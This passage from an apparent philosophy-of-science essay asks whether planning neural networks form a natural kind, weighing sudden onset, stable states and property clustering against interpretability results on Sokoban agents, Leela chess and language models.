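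Even then, the result would not settle whether planners are a natural kind. Halfway through training, the switching network looks ahead on 50 types of position and not on the other 50. It either plans on a particular type or doesn't, but the network as a whole is a planner only to some degree. Anyone who claims that planners are a natural kind therefore has to specify whether the members of that kind are networks or the mechanisms inside them.

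### When onset would count as evidence

These counterexamples show that neither inference is valid as a proof, but onset could still be evidence. For that, a sudden start would have to be more probable if planners are a kind than if they lie on a spectrum, or less probable. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

P(kind | onset) / P(spectrum | onset) = [P(kind) / P(spectrum)] × [P(onset | kind) / P(onset | spectrum)]

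If the last ratio is 1, observing the onset should not change anyone's opinion.

Imagine that 80 per cent of abilities that mark a kind start suddenly, compared with 30 per cent of abilities that lie on a spectrum. A researcher who thinks both possibilities equally likely then sees a sudden jump in a learning curve. How much she should learn from it depends on how often her measurements make a gradual start look sudden:

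| Gradual starts that look sudden | Chance of a jump if a kind | Chance of a jump if a spectrum | Ratio | Probability of a kind after seeing a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 50% | 90% | 65% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 90% | 98% | 93% | 1.05 | 51% |

All-or-nothing scoring and widely spaced checkpoints increase the share in the first column and make the jump less informative. Repeating the training would help little if she scored every run the same way, because the same distortion would affect all the curves. The figures of 80 and 30 per cent are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, but they may be close to each other, since networks learn so many different skills abruptly.

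The best argument that they do differ would start from *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems* (Serpico and Guala, 2025), which argues that some kinds consist of systems on the same path of development, and that a new kind begins where a path forks. In cancer, one of the paper's examples, a disturbance can push a population of cells out of one stable state, and the cells then tend to settle into another. There they resist small disturbances, and the change is hard to reverse even if its cause disappears. The states in between are relatively unstable, so few cells remain in them.

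This explains how a distribution can look continuous yet contain distinct kinds. Body mass index varies smoothly across a population, but Serpico and Guala suggest that some people in the middle are on their way to severe obesity or undernourishment, both of which are hard to leave. Similarly, two agrarian states may be alike in size and growth as their populations approach the limit their land can support, after which one expands its territory and the other collapses.

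A simple equation shows what the absence of stable intermediates would mean for a network. Let x be the strength of a lookahead mechanism, from 0 to 1, and suppose that training changes it according to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.4)

A mechanism fades away if its strength starts at 0.39 but grows towards 1 if it starts at 0.41. In the second case, growth is slow at first and 26 times as fast by the time its strength reaches 0.7, so a learning curve would be nearly flat and then climb steeply. If training worked like this for kinds but not for abilities on a spectrum, a sudden start would be evidence of a kind.

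However, this argument depends on the fork and the stable states, not on the shape of the visible curve. Serpico and Guala stress that two systems can closely resemble each other just after taking different paths, and may not differ noticeably until much later. A kind could therefore begin at a sharp fork while its observable properties develop slowly. They also think a system's kind depends more on the states it can still reach than on its past. They concede that some highly plastic cancer cells change gradually, and that people's interests help determine which of the many forks in nature are worth naming.

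Researchers could look for stable states directly by weakening a network's lookahead mechanism by various amounts and then continuing training. If there is a tipping point, the mechanism should recover fully from a small reduction and disappear after a large one. They could also train networks on datasets that differ in how often lookahead helps. If planning is a matter of degree, the mechanism's final strength should take many intermediate values across these networks. Nobody appears to have run these tests on a planning network.

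There is already some evidence that intermediate states can last. The mid-sized Qwen-3 models finished training with a mechanism for choosing "an" that was only partial and not fully reliable, though longer training might have strengthened it.

One can also argue that how suddenly planning appeared is irrelevant to a network's kind. Suppose one network acquired lookahead within a few hundred updates and another acquired it over its whole training run, but they ended up with identical weights. They would give the same output for every input and respond identically to every intervention. So would a copy of the file, which has never been trained. If we sort networks into kinds to predict what they do, all three belong to the same kind. Someone interested in their origins could still separate them, just as a geologist separates a meteorite from a similar rock formed on Earth.

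This argument is convincing about what makes a network a planner, but a sudden or gradual start could still be a clue to how networks differ. Real networks with different training histories have different weights, and the way an ability appeared could point to a difference researchers have not yet found. Examining the finished network would still be a more direct way to find it.

### Whether the properties of planning go together

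If planners are a kind in Boyd's or Khalidi's sense, several properties should tend to occur together. Researchers can measure four of them: a long horizon, causal use of the represented future steps, benefit from extra computation, and generalization to unfamiliar situations. Suppose they test 160 networks and find each property in half of them. If the properties are independent, about 10 networks (160/16) should have all four, about 10 should have none, and the other 140 or so should have one, two or three. If the properties form a tight cluster, nearly all the networks should have either all four or none.

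Most abilities improve with training and size, so a correlation alone could be misleading, and researchers would have to compare networks that perform equally well on the task overall. Khalidi's account suggests a further test. If lookahead is the core property, disabling it should also remove the benefit from extra computation and the ability to generalize, but withholding extra computation should leave lookahead intact.

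The recurrent Sokoban agent provides the strongest evidence for a cluster. It represents moves far in advance, its plans influence its behaviour, and the plans and the benefit from thinking steps developed together early in training. The agent had trained with four boxes, but Bush and colleagues show examples where it formed plans connecting boxes to targets in levels with five or six. It also did so when the researchers removed the player, so that no move was possible, although in some of these levels it later lost the plan entirely.

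These examples make it less likely that the agent relies on memorized positions. However, the examples and the interventions both come from the finished agent, so only two of the four properties have been shown to appear together during training. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in an agent that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general would learn to plan in other environments.

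Other Sokoban results show that a long planning horizon and a benefit from extra computation are at least partly separate features. The conventional network studied by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues could plan far ahead but could not benefit from thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues extended the recurrent agent's horizon just by strengthening existing connections, which shows that the horizon can vary by degrees.

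In the chess results, Leela can find a solution by looking ahead and then play something else. Khalidi's account allows for this, although it initially looks like a stronger objection to a cluster. Another cause can prevent a typical effect, so a tiger that cannot hunt because its surroundings have changed is still a tiger. Sandmann and colleagues found something comparable in the forgotten puzzles. In 63.4 per cent of them, the correct move was still ranked first after the network's last attention stage, and only the final processing step changed the ranking. When the researchers ran Leela as a full engine, enough search restored the correct move, though it took more search than when they used the move probabilities from the second-to-last layer.

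The override weakens the link between lookahead and behaviour but does not show that lookahead is absent. In a test of clustering, Leela's final move alone is therefore not enough to establish whether the network causally uses lookahead. Sandmann and colleagues point to related findings in language models, whose later layers can replace a correct answer when the prompt includes false examples.

The language-model results are stronger evidence against a single kind of planner. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets, and describe the result as "piecemeal planning abilities". As models get larger, they also get better at aiming for a future word before they get better at preparing the words leading up to it. If lookahead were a core property that reliably brought the others with it, these abilities should be more closely linked.

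Hanna and Ameisen also did not find components used only for planning. The feature that represents "accountant" before the model writes "an" seems to be an ordinary feature for that word, also active when the model is not planning. In the Spanish tests, the model needed the noun's gender to choose between "el" and "la", but the features for the upcoming noun also responded to its English equivalent, which has no grammatical gender.

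The successful cases share a pattern, in which a feature for the future word activates other features that prepare the text before it. This might be enough to group them as one broad kind of mechanism, but that kind would support few predictions about a whole model. Qwen3-14B uses this pattern to choose "an", but we cannot infer from that whether it plans its rhymes, let alone whether it would benefit from extra computation or search for ways to achieve a goal.
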